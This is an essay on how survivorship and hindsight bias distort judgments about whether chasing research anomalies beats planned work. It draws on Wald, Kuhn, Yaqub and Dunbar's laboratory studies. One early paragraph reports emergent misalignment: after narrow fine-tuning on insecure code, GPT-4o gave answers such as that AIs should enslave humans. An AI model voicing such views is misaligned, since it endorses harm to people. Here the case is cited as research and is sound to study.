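# Survivorship and hindsight bias in judging whether chasing research anomalies pays off

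## What is being compared, and the two biases that distort it

A research anomaly is a result that does not fit what the researcher expected. A researcher who finds one partway through a planned project can keep to the plan and leave the result unexplained, or put the plan aside and look for the cause. The investigation may uncover a bug in the code or lead to an unplanned discovery, and she has to decide whether to pursue it before she knows which.

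Advocates of chasing anomalies can point to well-known results that began that way in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. A recent example is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe training OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time (for instance, that AIs should enslave humans), while the original model gave none. The team found the effect while testing something else, and Jan Betley told Quanta Magazine (2025) it was "like a totally accidental finding".

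The case shows that following an oddity can be worthwhile. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether spending the same weeks on planned work would have produced more. Researchers and their funders need to know both, but the available evidence is usually a list of famous successes.

### Chases, plans and yield

An anomaly is an observation that differs from what the researcher expected or the theory in use predicted. Lightman and Gingerich, in *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, define it more narrowly as an observed fact that is hard to explain within the existing conceptual framework. The wider definition better suits the decision whether to pursue an anomaly, because the researcher does not know at first whether existing theory can explain the result, and finding out is much of the work.

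A chase is one decision to spend time on one anomaly, whatever comes of it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn describes a famous example from 1895 in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The physicist Wilhelm Röntgen interrupted a study of cathode rays because a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus glowed when it should have stayed dark. He then spent seven weeks investigating, rarely leaving the laboratory, before he announced X-rays. That counts as one chase, and it would still have counted as one if he had traced the glow to a crack in the shielding after two days and gone back to his cathode rays.

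Anomaly-driven research begins when someone diverts effort from the current plan to explain an anomaly. In agenda-driven research, the researcher fixes the question and the purpose before the results that shape the work come in.

The yield of either practice is the value of its results divided by the cost of all attempts, failures included. For n attempts with values v and costs c:

yield = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

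For a researcher with an odd result, chasing anomalies is worthwhile if it yields more for the resources used than the planned work it displaces. A failed chase produces little or nothing, but all the resources it used count when calculating the yield. The known successes came from a total of n attempts, and n is called the denominator because a success rate divides by it.

Judging whether chasing anomalies is worthwhile requires knowing how many chases and planned projects were attempted and how long they took, which histories of discovery tend to leave out. *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, by the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani, holds that the discoveries with the greatest impact are more likely to be serendipitous. Suppose that is true, and that a field produces ten major results in a decade, six from 600 chases and four from 100 planned projects (the numbers are invented).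 One chase in 100 led to a major result, against one planned project in 25, so planning looks four times better. But if a chase takes a week and a project takes a year, the field got one major result for every 100 weeks of chasing and one for every 1,300 weeks of planned work, so chasing looks thirteen times better. Six of the ten major results began as chases in both comparisons, so that share alone can't show which approach is better.

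### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a practice from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen. The standard example comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American bombers returned from missions with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and the military proposed putting armour where the holes were. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, objected that planes hit in the engines were missing from the sample because they had crashed, so the armour should go around the engines.

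In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Bill Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of the story. Wald's surviving memoranda are highly technical and give the military no advice. But the core of the story holds up. W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same group as Wald, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts of aircraft that showed the most hits, and that Wald devised methods to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

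The memoranda are more instructive than the legend, because they show what it takes to correct the error. In one example that Casselman works through, 400 planes set out and 380 return, 320 of them untouched and 60 with between one and five hits. An observer who knows only the airfield sees 60 damaged planes, every one of which got home, and may conclude that a hit seldom brings a bomber down. Wald had one more figure, the 400. If enemy fire accounts for all 20 missing planes, then it struck 80 planes and brought down a quarter of them. If, as a rough approximation, every hit is equally dangerous, the chance q of surviving a single hit solves the equation

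0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The figures on the left are the shares of all 400 planes that came back with one, two, three, four and five hits, and 0.20 is the share that took any hits. The answer is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing the plane down.

Wald could do this because he knew how many planes had taken off and could make a defensible assumption about what had happened to the missing ones. Published discoveries are like the planes that returned, but we usually don't know how many anomalies researchers pursued and have no good basis for assuming what happened to the rest. A researcher who spends three weeks on a strange result and traces it to a fault in her own code has little reason to write it up.

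Meenakshi Prabhune's *Failing to Succeed* makes the same complaint about the best-loved story of this kind, Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin, which began in 1928 when he noticed that a mould contaminating his culture plates held back the growth of bacteria. Prabhune writes that the more realistic outcome of a spoiled experiment is that researchers lose time, samples and effort and get nothing in return. She is a science journalist describing what her profession chooses to cover, and she doesn't count the failures. Still, a reader who knows only the successes will overestimate how often chasing anomalies pays off, though it would take data to show by how much.

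### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature of more than 800 papers, opens with a malpractice suit. A physician fails to detect a tumour in an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. In court, a second physician, who has a later X-ray that clearly shows the tumour, testifies that the first should have seen it. The second physician may be sincere, but he can no longer judge the early image without being influenced by what the later one shows.

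Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias, and all three appear in scientists' accounts of discoveries. The lowest is a distortion of memory ("I said it would happen"), in which a researcher remembers thinking the odd result was important from the start, though she spent only an afternoon on it at the time. The next is a belief in inevitability ("It had to happen"), as when people say that a result like that was bound to lead somewhere. The highest is a belief in one's own foresight ("I knew it would happen"), which harms advice the most because it leads researchers to mistake a lucky choice for a skill that others should copy.

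Two of the reviewed findings on hindsight bias apply to anomalies. A good story strengthens the bias, because a beginning, middle and end make events look obvious and inevitable. A surprising outcome can also strengthen it, but only if people find a coherent explanation for the surprise. A successful chase nearly always meets that condition, because somebody explained the anomaly. Retold discoveries should therefore be among the least reliable evidence of how promising an anomaly seemed at the time.

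Learning from outcomes is still reasonable. Roese and Vohs argue that hindsight is useful when people apply it to present actions and future plans, but misleading when they use it to grade a past decision. Researchers who now know that narrow training can produce broad misalignment have good reason to test for it, but not to infer that the first person to see a strange answer from a model had obviously good evidence of a major finding.

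Hindsight can even change which observations people class as anomalies. Lightman and Gingerich argue that scientists recognise certain anomalies as such only after a new theory offers a compelling explanation for them, a process they call retrorecognition. Until then, scientists working in the old framework take the peculiar facts as givens or ignore them. A historian's list of anomalies that led to breakthroughs may therefore include some that no scientist at the time could have decided to chase, because none saw anything odd.

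### Two separate errors

Survivorship bias hides the anomaly chases that failed, and hindsight bias makes the successful ones look like obvious choices. Counting the failures corrects the first bias but not the second.

Suppose a laboratory chases forty anomalies in a year, spending about the same time on each, and two of them lead to important papers. An outsider who has heard only of those two papers thinks that chasing anomalies works very well. Once he sees the full list, he knows the rate was two in forty, and the survivorship bias is gone. But he also knows how each chase ended, so the two successes seem to stand out, and the other thirty-eight look like the logging faults and mislabelled files they turned out to be. This hindsight bias makes him too optimistic again, because he concludes that a sensible researcher would have chased only the two good anomalies, and that sensible chasing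 therefore yields twenty times what the list implies.

Hindsight bias affects judgments of failures as readily as judgments of successes. In another of Roese and Vohs's examples, a manager hires someone with solid credentials who then does badly, and senior management uncovers "warning signs" that the manager supposedly should have noticed. People find warning signs in the same way after a researcher chases an anomaly and fails.

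The reverse is just as possible. A laboratory might have dated notes showing that its two successes looked like long shots when it took them on, but no record of what else it tried. Its members would not overestimate their foresight, but they still could not tell whether chasing anomalies had been worth the time.

### Kuhn's two remarks and Loeb's argument

People who favour following anomalies can cite Kuhn. "Discovery commences with the awareness of anomaly", he writes in chapter VI of *Structure*, meaning the recognition that nature has violated the expectations that govern ordinary research. Two chapters later he warns that the scientist who stops to examine every anomaly he notes "will seldom get significant work done". The remarks are compatible because the first traces discoveries back to their origins, while the second considers what comes of pursuing anomalies in general. A researcher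 deciding whether to pursue an anomaly can take only the second view.

Kuhn also describes cases in which leaving an anomaly alone did no harm. Newton's theory long gave wrong figures for the speed of sound and the motion of Mercury, and physicists set both discrepancies aside. Experiments on heat, done for another purpose, resolved the first. General relativity resolved the second, but it came out of a crisis that the Mercury discrepancy had not helped cause. Kuhn thinks there is probably no fully general answer to what makes an anomaly worth concentrated effort. He lists features that mattered in the past, such as a conflict with a theory's most basic claims or an obstacle to a practical use like calendar design, but calls his cases "characteristic but scarcely prescriptive".

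He also complicates the contrast between planned and unplanned work. Researchers notice an anomaly only when they have precise expectations, and planned research supplies those expectations. At least one other investigator saw the same glow as Röntgen but discovered nothing. If anomalies are in part a by-product of planned research, a field that gave up planning in order to chase them would soon find fewer.

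In Scientific American's *The Power of Anomalies*, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb argues that scientists should pay more attention to anomalies and not dismiss them hastily on a first impression. Classical physics could not explain the spectrum of light that a hot body gives off, and the attempt to explain it led to quantum mechanics. Dan Shechtman's accidental discovery of quasicrystals in 1982 contradicted the textbooks and met with disbelief, but it brought him a Nobel Prize in 2011. Loeb grants that most anomalies come from faulty interpretation or systematic error, such as the recent claims that neutrinos travel faster than light and that gravitational waves from the early universe were unusually strong.

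That position is reasonable despite the concession, because a practice that fails most of the time can still have the higher yield if failures use few resources and successes are large. Loeb's examples cannot show this, since he chose them because they turned out well and doesn't say what resources any of them took. Some of them are also not about chasing anomalies. The case of Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin is about how scientists receive unwelcome conclusions. She suggested at her PhD defence in 1925 that the sun is mostly hydrogen, and a senior astronomer talked her out of drawing that conclusion in the published thesis.

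Loeb draws the opposite lesson from selection bias. In Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*, he compares neglected breakthroughs to ants in a kitchen, where for every one he sees there must be many more out of view. Mendel's work on heredity was ignored for three decades before others rediscovered it, so other work of that quality has presumably been lost for good. He may well be right, but the unseen part of the record also includes leads that someone followed without result. Good leads that nobody followed suggest that researchers chase too few, while the failed pursuits lower the yield of the chasing they already do. Knowing that the visible cases are a biased sample does not show how many there are of each kind.

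To judge fairly, we therefore first have to establish which celebrated discoveries really came from chasing an anomaly, because a misclassified discovery distorts every figure calculated afterwards. We then have to count or estimate the failed chases, and reconstruct how each anomaly looked when someone decided to follow it. Finally, we have to estimate the value of the successes, subtract the value of whatever other researchers would soon have found anyway, and compare the result with the planned work that the chases displaced.

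## Deciding which discoveries really came from chasing an anomaly

Deciding whether a past discovery came from chasing an anomaly or following a plan depends on what scientists wrote and said afterwards, and these accounts are unreliable. Scientists tend to present accidental discoveries as planned when they write for journals, while popular histories often present planned ones as accidental.

### Accidents written up as plans

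Dieter Braun and Albert Libchaber found that DNA molecules in a small vessel gather in certain spots if one part of the vessel is much hotter than another. The concentration can be 1,000 times higher there than elsewhere. The effect may bear on the origin of life, because the molecules that preceded life probably had to become concentrated before any could copy themselves. Braun told a journalist that he had stumbled on the effect during a different experiment, on the heating of reactants, but a reader of the journal paper could easily think that he and Libchaber had set out to look for such a mechanism. The journalist, who recalls the case in Physics Today's *Pretending to hypothesize* (2012), put the accident into his news story because it added drama. He thinks the researchers left it out of their paper for clarity.

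The omission does nothing to weaken the result. But anyone who classifies discoveries by reading journal papers would file this one under planned research.

For *The Role of Hypotheses in Biomechanical Research* (2012), the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom and the biologist McNeill Alexander read 100 recent papers in biomechanics, which applies physics to living bodies, 50 from each of two journals. They separated papers that really tested a hypothesis from those in which the hypothesis seemed to have had no influence on the study. In 58 of the papers, the researchers said they were testing a hypothesis. In about 18 of those 58 (31%), Rowbottom and Alexander at least strongly suspected that the hypothesis was there only for presentation. None of the 100 papers gave exploration as its aim.

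Biomechanists described their work differently when a colleague asked. Before the study began, Alexander invited 11 well-regarded researchers to classify the three papers they considered their best. Physics Today reports that 15% of those papers (about five of 33) were "fishing expeditions", or open-ended searches. This suggests that the true figure is above zero, but the gap between 15% and zero doesn't measure how much exploration goes unreported in journals, because the researchers classified their favourite papers rather than a sample of all their work.

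Not all of the 18 suspect papers hide an accidental discovery. In one, two biologists said they were testing whether feeding affects how well an insect flies. They admitted they already knew that well-fed and starving butterflies fly differently, so Rowbottom and Alexander concluded that the biologists were really measuring a known effect. The experiment was planned, and the hypothesis was added to it. Rowbottom and Alexander's study therefore gives good reason to distrust stated aims, but it does not estimate how many discoveries began by accident.

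Researchers have several reasons to leave accidents out of their accounts of discoveries. One colleague told Alexander that he did hypothesis-driven research because his British funding council favoured it. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, adds that scientists may fear that admitting an accident will make their achievement look undeserved, and that editors and referees may cut the accident from a paper as a digression.

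Sometimes a published paper retains a trace of the accident behind a discovery. The physician Lewis Thomas injected rabbits with a plant enzyme and noticed that their ears flopped, which eventually led him to a discovery about rheumatic fever. In his 1956 paper, he wrote only that he gave the injections "for reasons not relevant to the present discussion". McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) point out in *Serendipity in the Sciences* that the two sociologists who later studied the case first learned of the accident from a newspaper.

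### Plans retold as accidents

Outside the journals, an accident makes the story of a discovery more appealing. Copeland (2023), in *Serendipity and the History of the Philosophy of Science*, observes that accidents and dreams give discovery an air of magic that suits storytelling. Writers can create that effect by leaving out the years of planned work that came first.

Paul Ehrlich's drug Salvarsan is an extreme example. Ehrlich was committed to the idea that a chemical could selectively kill a disease-causing microbe, and he tested one preparation after another until the 606th worked. He found exactly the kind of drug he was looking for, by a method designed to find it, yet writers have called the discovery serendipitous. He could not have known which preparation would work, but uncertainty about the outcome is a normal part of planned research and doesn't make the result an anomaly.

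Charles Goodyear's case is less clear-cut. He discovered how to make rubber that withstands heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. A short version of the story leaves out that he had already been searching for such a method for about ten years. The accident answered the question he was already working on, so he didn't have to put his plan aside to pursue it.

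Penicillin, the most famous case, is harder to settle. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) notes that in his Nobel Prize speech Alexander Fleming stressed the part accident played. But Yaqub points to an earlier discovery. In the 1920s a drop from Fleming's runny nose fell on a culture dish and destroyed some of the bacteria, which led him to lysozyme, a natural substance that breaks bacteria open. According to Yaqub, this experience put Fleming on the alert, so he noticed when a contaminating mould had a similar effect. In a stronger version of the argument, Fleming was already looking for more substances like lysozyme when he saw the mould, which would make penicillin a success for planned search.

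The lysozyme story supports the weaker claim, that earlier experience helped Fleming recognise the effect, much better than the stronger one, that he was searching for it. A researcher who has seen an effect once is more likely to recognise it again, whatever she is working on. To show that Fleming was searching, a historian would need a dated notebook entry giving the purpose of the contaminated plate, or a run of earlier experiments with the same aim, and Yaqub cites neither.

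Accounts of Hans Christian Oersted's discovery of electromagnetism in 1820 have a similar gap. Yaqub describes him heating a wire with an electric current and noticing that a nearby compass needle moved each time he switched the current on. Louis Pasteur also told the story, to argue that chance favours only the prepared mind. Neither explains why the compass was on the table. The needle's movement was the result of a planned test if Oersted had put the compass there to see whether a current affects a magnet, but an anomaly if it was there for some other purpose.

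Both stories come from collections whose compilers did not verify them. Yaqub worked from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, who gathered tales of accidental discovery for decades and wrote notes in the margins to check their authenticity. In most cases, Merton could not settle the question either way. Yaqub wanted examples for building a classification and required only that they be plausible. Without laboratory records to back either version, penicillin and the compass should stay unclassified and be left out of any tally of successful chases.

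### Yaqub's four types of serendipity

Yaqub's classification is still useful because it separates several things that people call "serendipity". He compiled a database of 118 examples from Merton's papers, compared them with hundreds more from other sources, and found that they differed in whether the researcher was working on a defined problem at the time and in what problem the discovery solved. These two differences give four types, which he named after the writer Horace Walpole, who coined the word in 1754, and three people who later studied research.

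| Type | Defined problem at the time? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear's heat-resistant rubber |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina |
| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Saccharin, found when a chemist studying sugars noticed a sweet taste on his hands |
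| Stephanian | No | A problem that arose later | Safety glass, from a dropped flask whose pieces stuck to a film inside it |

Yaqub uses the types to challenge a common argument in science policy, that accidental discoveries show the value of research without a set goal. In the Mertonian and Walpolian types, the researcher had a goal. If these types are common, accidental discoveries aren't necessarily a reason to fund research without a goal over research with one, or the reverse.

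However, the types don't show whether anyone chased an anomaly. Goodyear stayed on his original problem after his accident, while Pfizer had to change what it was developing the drug for. Yaqub puts X-rays in the Bushian type on the grounds that Röntgen was tinkering with another physicist's experiments with no particular problem in mind. But Röntgen did have a line of work, and Kuhn says he interrupted it for seven weeks to investigate the glow. So the same discovery can come from both untargeted research and chasing an anomaly.

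The type can also depend on how much of the story the classifier includes. Yaqub points out that someone who looked only at the moment by the stove would take Goodyear's work for untargeted research and call the discovery Bushian. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant when he found Teflon, a polymer that was then too expensive to use. Yaqub classes the discovery at that point as Stephanian, a solution without a problem. When the polymer turned out to suit gaskets for equipment used in making the atomic bomb, Yaqub reclassifies the discovery as Walpolian, although nothing about Plunkett's original decision had changed. A classification meant for judging decisions has to rest on what happened at the time, or hindsight will affect how cases are classified before they are counted.

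### How the definition drives the count

Estimates of how often discoveries begin by accident range from about 1% to 50%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

The lowest figures come from Citation Classics, a series of commentaries by researchers on their own highly cited papers. *Using 'Citation Classics' to study the incidence of serendipity in scientific discovery* (Campanario, 1996) analysed 205 commentaries on papers among the 400 most cited in recent science. In 17 of them (8.3%), the researchers reported that chance or luck had played a part. But McCay-Peet and Wells note that only one to two per cent of the Citation Classics use the word "serendipity", so a count based on that word would have been several times smaller.

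Campanario's 17 cases include both researchers who reached their goal by accident and researchers who found something unrelated to their goal. Goodyear would have qualified, although he never left his plan. The share that began with someone chasing an anomaly could therefore be well below 8.3%. It could also be higher, because a scientist asked to comment on a famous paper need not mention how the work started.

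Ross and colleagues give a 17% rate of serendipitous discovery from a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers, citing *Tales of the Unexpected* by Herbert, Plume and colleagues (2022). The meaning of that figure depends on the survey question, which they don't give. For example, if 100 researchers had each published 50 papers, and 17 of the researchers had each made one accidental discovery, then 17% of the researchers would have made such a discovery, but only 0.34% of the papers would report one.

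*Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won a Nobel Prize, and finds a reported moment of serendipity in about one in six. That is nearly the same share as in the survey, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the survey covered whatever working researchers had in mind in 2016 rather than history's greatest discoveries. *Predictable serendipity* also argues that what looks like chance usually follows the first use of a powerful new tool, such as the discharge tube that revealed X-rays. A researcher who points a new instrument at something to see what turns up is exploring, and she may have no plan to abandon when she finds something.

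Ross and colleagues mention a still higher estimate of 33%, but the article they cite for it is about anti-cancer drugs. In drug research, a compound developed for one disease can turn out to treat another, as Viagra did. A rate from that field may not hold for physics or computer science.

The highest widely circulated estimate is that 30–50% of all scientific discoveries are accidental in some sense, which Wikipedia's *Role of chance in scientific discoveries* credits to the psychologist Kevin Dunbar and his colleagues. Later, the article gives the range as 33% to 50% and calls the discoveries "unexpected", although it cites the same reference for both statements. Times Higher Education's *How to enhance your chances of serendipitous research discoveries*, an article sponsored by the publisher Elsevier, gives "up to 50 per cent" and attributes the figure to "some observers".

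Reports of Dunbar's research observing scientists in their laboratories do contain a figure of about half, but it is the share of results that were unexpected. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* reports that more than 50% of the scientists' data was unexpected, and The Varsity's *Learning from our mistakes* (2010) reports that over half of their findings were. The most likely explanation is that people repeating the figure changed it from a share of results to a share of discoveries.

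The share of discoveries that began with an anomaly can be very different from the share of anomalies that lead to a discovery. Imagine a laboratory that obtains 200 results in a year, 100 of them unexpected, and makes four discoveries, one of which began with an unexpected result. A quarter of its discoveries were accidental, but only one in a hundred of its unexpected results led to a discovery. The second figure is closer to what a researcher with an odd result wants to know, and it can't be calculated from the share of discoveries that were accidental alone. If half of all results really are unexpected, researchers have an enormous number of anomalies to choose from, and most of them must lead to no discovery.

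### A rule for classifying cases

Even a perfect count of serendipitous discoveries would have survivorship bias. As Copeland writes, an accident doesn't become serendipitous science until others accept it as a discovery.

A better approach is to classify each case by the decision to divert effort, using dated records from the time, and to ignore the finished discovery. A reviewer would first establish what the researcher was planning the day before the odd result appeared, then look for unplanned time or materials used to explain it. If she found any, the case would count as a chase from the date they were first used, even if the cause turned out a week later to be a faulty thermometer. If the work continued as planned, the case would count as agenda-driven, however surprising the result. If the records could not settle the question, she would mark the case unresolved and report how many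 such cases there were.

The best evidence comes from records that researchers kept for their own use, such as laboratory notebooks, messages to colleagues and logs of experiments. Grant proposals are also dated, but they are weaker evidence of a plan. Yaqub warns that investigators write what they think will win the money, which may differ from what they expect or intend to do. He is also sceptical of hunches that scientists report after the event, and compares them to a lottery winner's claim to have known all along that she would win.

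Under this rule, Ehrlich and Goodyear were both agenda-driven. Röntgen's seven weeks count as a chase if his records support Kuhn's account. Fleming would count as a chaser if he turned from other work to study the mould, even though he had learned what to look for from lysozyme. The rule works less well when the plan was vague. The chemist who discovered saccharin had a broad assignment to study the properties of sugar, and it is hard to say what would have counted as leaving it. In such cases, the only usable plan may be the work laid out for that week.

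Many discoveries are mixed cases, in which a researcher comes across an anomaly during a planned project. Emergent misalignment is one. Caetano Reis e Sousa, an immunologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, described another to The Scientist. His team was studying how the immune system detects damaged tissue, particularly the role of a protein called Gc globulin. The researchers engineered mice that lacked the protein and found that these mice resisted tumours. Then they noticed that ordinary mice also became resistant if they shared a cage with the engineered ones.

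Since the ordinary mice still had the protein, its absence could not explain their resistance. Reis e Sousa recalls that the team decided to try to find out what was happening, even if it was "completely different" from the original hypothesis. Mice eat each other's droppings, so the researchers transplanted faecal material between animals and found that gut microbes were involved. Because Gc globulin also binds vitamin D, they fed mice a diet rich in the vitamin, and this too increased resistance to tumours. They published the work in 2024 under a title about vitamin D, microbes and cancer immunity, none of which had been the subject of the original project.

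Under the rule, the work was agenda-driven up to the observation about cage-mates, and a chase began when the team committed to explaining that observation. The transplants and the vitamin D experiments belong to that one chase because each was a step towards explaining the same anomaly. Calling the whole discovery either planned or accidental would be a poor classification. The planned project supplied the engineered mice, without which there would have been nothing to notice, but nobody had meant to study vitamin D.

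This classification is provisional because it relies on Reis e Sousa's memory of a decision that turned out well. Minutes of the meeting where the team discussed the cage-mates would be better evidence, as would a dated order for the first transplant experiment. Either would also show how much of the planned work the team put off.

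## Counting the anomalies that were dropped

Researchers notice some anomalies but don't investigate them, and investigate others until they find a mundane cause or run out of patience. Only the second group lowers the yield of chasing anomalies, because ignoring an anomaly takes no research time, although it may mean missing a discovery.

Histories of discovery include few of either kind. The closest thing to a count comes from psychologists who observed scientists at work and recorded how the scientists handled odd results as they came up.

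### How often results surprise scientists

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar began observing scientists during a sabbatical at Stanford in the early 1990s, according to The Transmitter's *In memoriam*. He attended laboratory meetings, interviewed researchers and read their grant proposals and draft papers. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-authored, analyses tapes of 12 such meetings, four from each of three leading molecular biology laboratories at one American university.

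The meetings covered 28 projects and 165 experiments, on questions such as how HIV gets into a cell. The experiments produced 417 results, and 223 of them (53%) went against the scientists' predictions. This share of results matches the "about half" that other writers repeated as a share of discoveries.

A smaller count from an immunology laboratory gave a similar result. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994), a master's thesis supervised by Dunbar, examined four meetings at which two researchers presented 16 experiments with 70 conditions. Baker classed 27 outcomes as unexpected, 22 as expected and 21 as indeterminate, so surprises made up 39% of the total, or 55% of the outcomes she could classify. However, she chose one presenter because an important discovery came up at his second meeting. She balanced him with a presenter who had no major advance to report, but half of her sample still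 came from a known success.

Dunbar told Wired that more than 75% of the data in some laboratories was unexpected (the Foresight Institute reproduces his remarks). The three laboratories in the 2004 study had very similar outcomes, so the higher figure probably comes from other laboratories or a different way of counting.

Anomalies can turn up even faster when scientists look through fresh data. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers for 53 minutes as they studied images of a ring galaxy, and a physicist for 15 minutes as he checked his computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The astronomers remarked on 27 features of their data, nine of them anomalous, or about one anomaly every six minutes. The physicist remarked on nine features, four of them anomalous, or about one every four minutes.

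Three scientists are too few to establish a general rate, and an odd contour line on a screen is a smaller anomaly than a failed prediction in a biology experiment. But even at a tenth of the astronomers' rate, twenty hours of data analysis would produce about twenty anomalies. Explaining them all would take forty weeks if each took two, so researchers have to leave most of them alone.

### What scientists do with the surprises

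The molecular biologists at first attributed 196 of the 223 unexpected results (88%) to errors in method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They still followed up most of the results, and when a result recurred they often changed their minds about it.

| What happened | Results | Share of the unexpected results |
|---|---|---|
| The result went against the prediction | 223 | 100% |
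| The scientists followed it up | 154 | 69% |
| The oddity recurred | 84 | 38% |
| The scientists then explained it by theory | 51 | 23% |

Interviews after the meetings suggested that the scientists suspected their methods because they knew how often methods go wrong. The follow-ups partly support this suspicion, since the odd result failed to return in 70 of 154 cases. The scientists still blamed the method for 33 of the 84 odd results that recurred. Recurrence doesn't rule out a fault, because a badly calibrated instrument will give the same wrong reading twice.

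The last row of the table counts explanations that scientists offered in meetings. Some of those may have been wrong or trivial, so the row doesn't give a success rate for chasing anomalies. The 154 follow-ups can't be counted as 154 chases either, because they include similar control conditions in other experiments, which the scientists might have run anyway. Fugelsang and colleagues also give no figures for how long any follow-up took. Their study is good evidence that anomalies are common and that many disappear on a second look, but it can't show whether investigating them was worth the effort.

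The same team tested the initial reluctance on 32 students, who judged whether a red pill made people happy. The students first read an account of how the pill worked, which sometimes made the effect plausible and sometimes gave the pill no direct way to cause it. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 2.03 points higher after strong evidence than after weak evidence when the effect seemed plausible, but only 1.27 points higher when it did not. This difference was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 cases, but no longer after 40. So people may discount an anomaly at first because it clashes with their theory, and accept it only if somebody keeps collecting data, which doesn't happen when a researcher sees an oddity once and never repeats it.

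Baker found much less explaining away. She classified stretches of reasoning about unexpected findings by their purpose, and 161 tried to build theory while only 18 tried to dismiss the finding. The contrast with the later study is partly due to Fugelsang and colleagues counting each finding once, whereas a finding that Baker's immunologists argued over at length could contribute many stretches of reasoning. Four to ten of the 27 unexpected findings took up much of the attention, and 13 led to no new hypothesis from anyone, so a laboratory can seem absorbed by its anomalies and still drop about half of them.

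The astronomers also gave anomalies more attention than other features. On average, they referred back to an anomaly 7.4 times while looking at the same image, compared with 1.7 times for an expected feature. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. Trickett, Trafton and colleagues divided the same sessions differently in *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data* and got only 3.0 for the physicist's anomalies, so the method of counting changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

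One exchange shows why the astronomers would be unlikely to give an accurate count, a year later, of the anomalies they had dropped that afternoon. They had noticed a part of the galaxy with plenty of gas but no sign of new stars. After several failed explanations, one of them said, "Can't ignore it. Yeah, well…Gloss over it." They moved on, but came back to the gas several times in the next 20 minutes, proposed four more hypotheses and discussed whether collecting more data would be worthwhile.

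Dunbar went further, telling Wired that it isn't feasible to pursue all the unexpected data and that scientists "often choose badly" among it. The counts support him on feasibility. But to show that scientists choose badly, he would have to know what the discarded results would have led to, and neither the 2004 paper nor Baker's thesis gives a count of missed discoveries. The Foresight Institute post that quotes him is more forgiving. Its example of a typical anomaly is a batch of filter paper with a surface irregularity that affects one protein, which is of no use to anyone running a different experiment. It is plausible that most anomalies are like this, but the post gives no count either.

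### How hidden failures inflate the success rate

Dunbar and his colleagues could see results that would never have reached a journal. Most people who judge whether anomalies are worth chasing have to rely on the attempts they hear about, and a short formula shows how much this can mislead them.

Suppose a share p of all attempts succeed. An outsider hears about a success with probability s and about a failure with probability f. Visible successes then make up a share ps of all attempts, and visible failures a share (1 − p)f. The success rate among the attempts he knows about is

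visible success rate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If successes and failures are equally easy to see, s and f cancel and he sees the true rate. The visible rate rises as failures become harder to see.

In an invented example, researchers chase 2,000 anomalies and make 2,000 attempts within named, funded research agendas. In both groups 5% succeed, and outsiders hear about 90% of the successes. Each group has 90 visible successes and 1,900 failures. Researchers drop failed chases quietly, so outsiders hear about only 5% of them, or 95. The visible success rate for chasing is 90 out of 185, or 49%. Funded agendas have names, budgets and people who ask what became of them, so outsiders hear about half of the failed attempts, or 950. Their visible success rate is 90 out of 1,040, or 9%. Chasing looks more than five times as successful as planned work, although the true rates are equal.

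The same relation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

visible odds = true odds × (s / f)

In the example, visibility multiplies the apparent odds of success by 18 for chases and by 1.8 for funded agendas. Only the ratio of s to f matters, so more press coverage of science doesn't correct the bias if it covers successes and failures in the same proportions as before. Calculating the true success rate from the visible one requires knowing this ratio. A visible rate of 49% implies a true rate of 5% if the ratio is 18, but 34% if it is 1.8.

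Researchers' habit of writing up accidental discoveries as planned work has the opposite effect, making chasing anomalies look less successful. If half of the successful chases that outsiders hear about are written up this way, outsiders recognise only 45% of all successful chases. The visible success rate of chasing then falls from 49% to 32%, which is still more than six times the true rate.

### What one success costs

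A success rate leaves out how long the attempts took. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory chases 40 anomalies and spends two weeks on each. Six look promising enough for another 12 weeks of work, and one of the six leads to an important result.

| Chases | Weeks on each | Total researcher-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 34 dropped after the first look | 2 | 68 |
| 5 followed further without a result | 14 | 70 |
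| 1 that led to the important result | 14 | 14 |
| All 40 | | 152 |

The story of the discovery covers only 14 of the 152 weeks the laboratory spent chasing anomalies. A fair comparison would set the results of all 152 weeks against what the laboratory would have produced if one person had spent that time, about three years, on planned work.

Asking the laboratory's members about their failures would correct only part of the error. They would probably remember the five long ones, which bring the total to 84 weeks. They are much less likely to remember the 34 oddities that each took two weeks and led to nothing, yet those account for 45% of the time.

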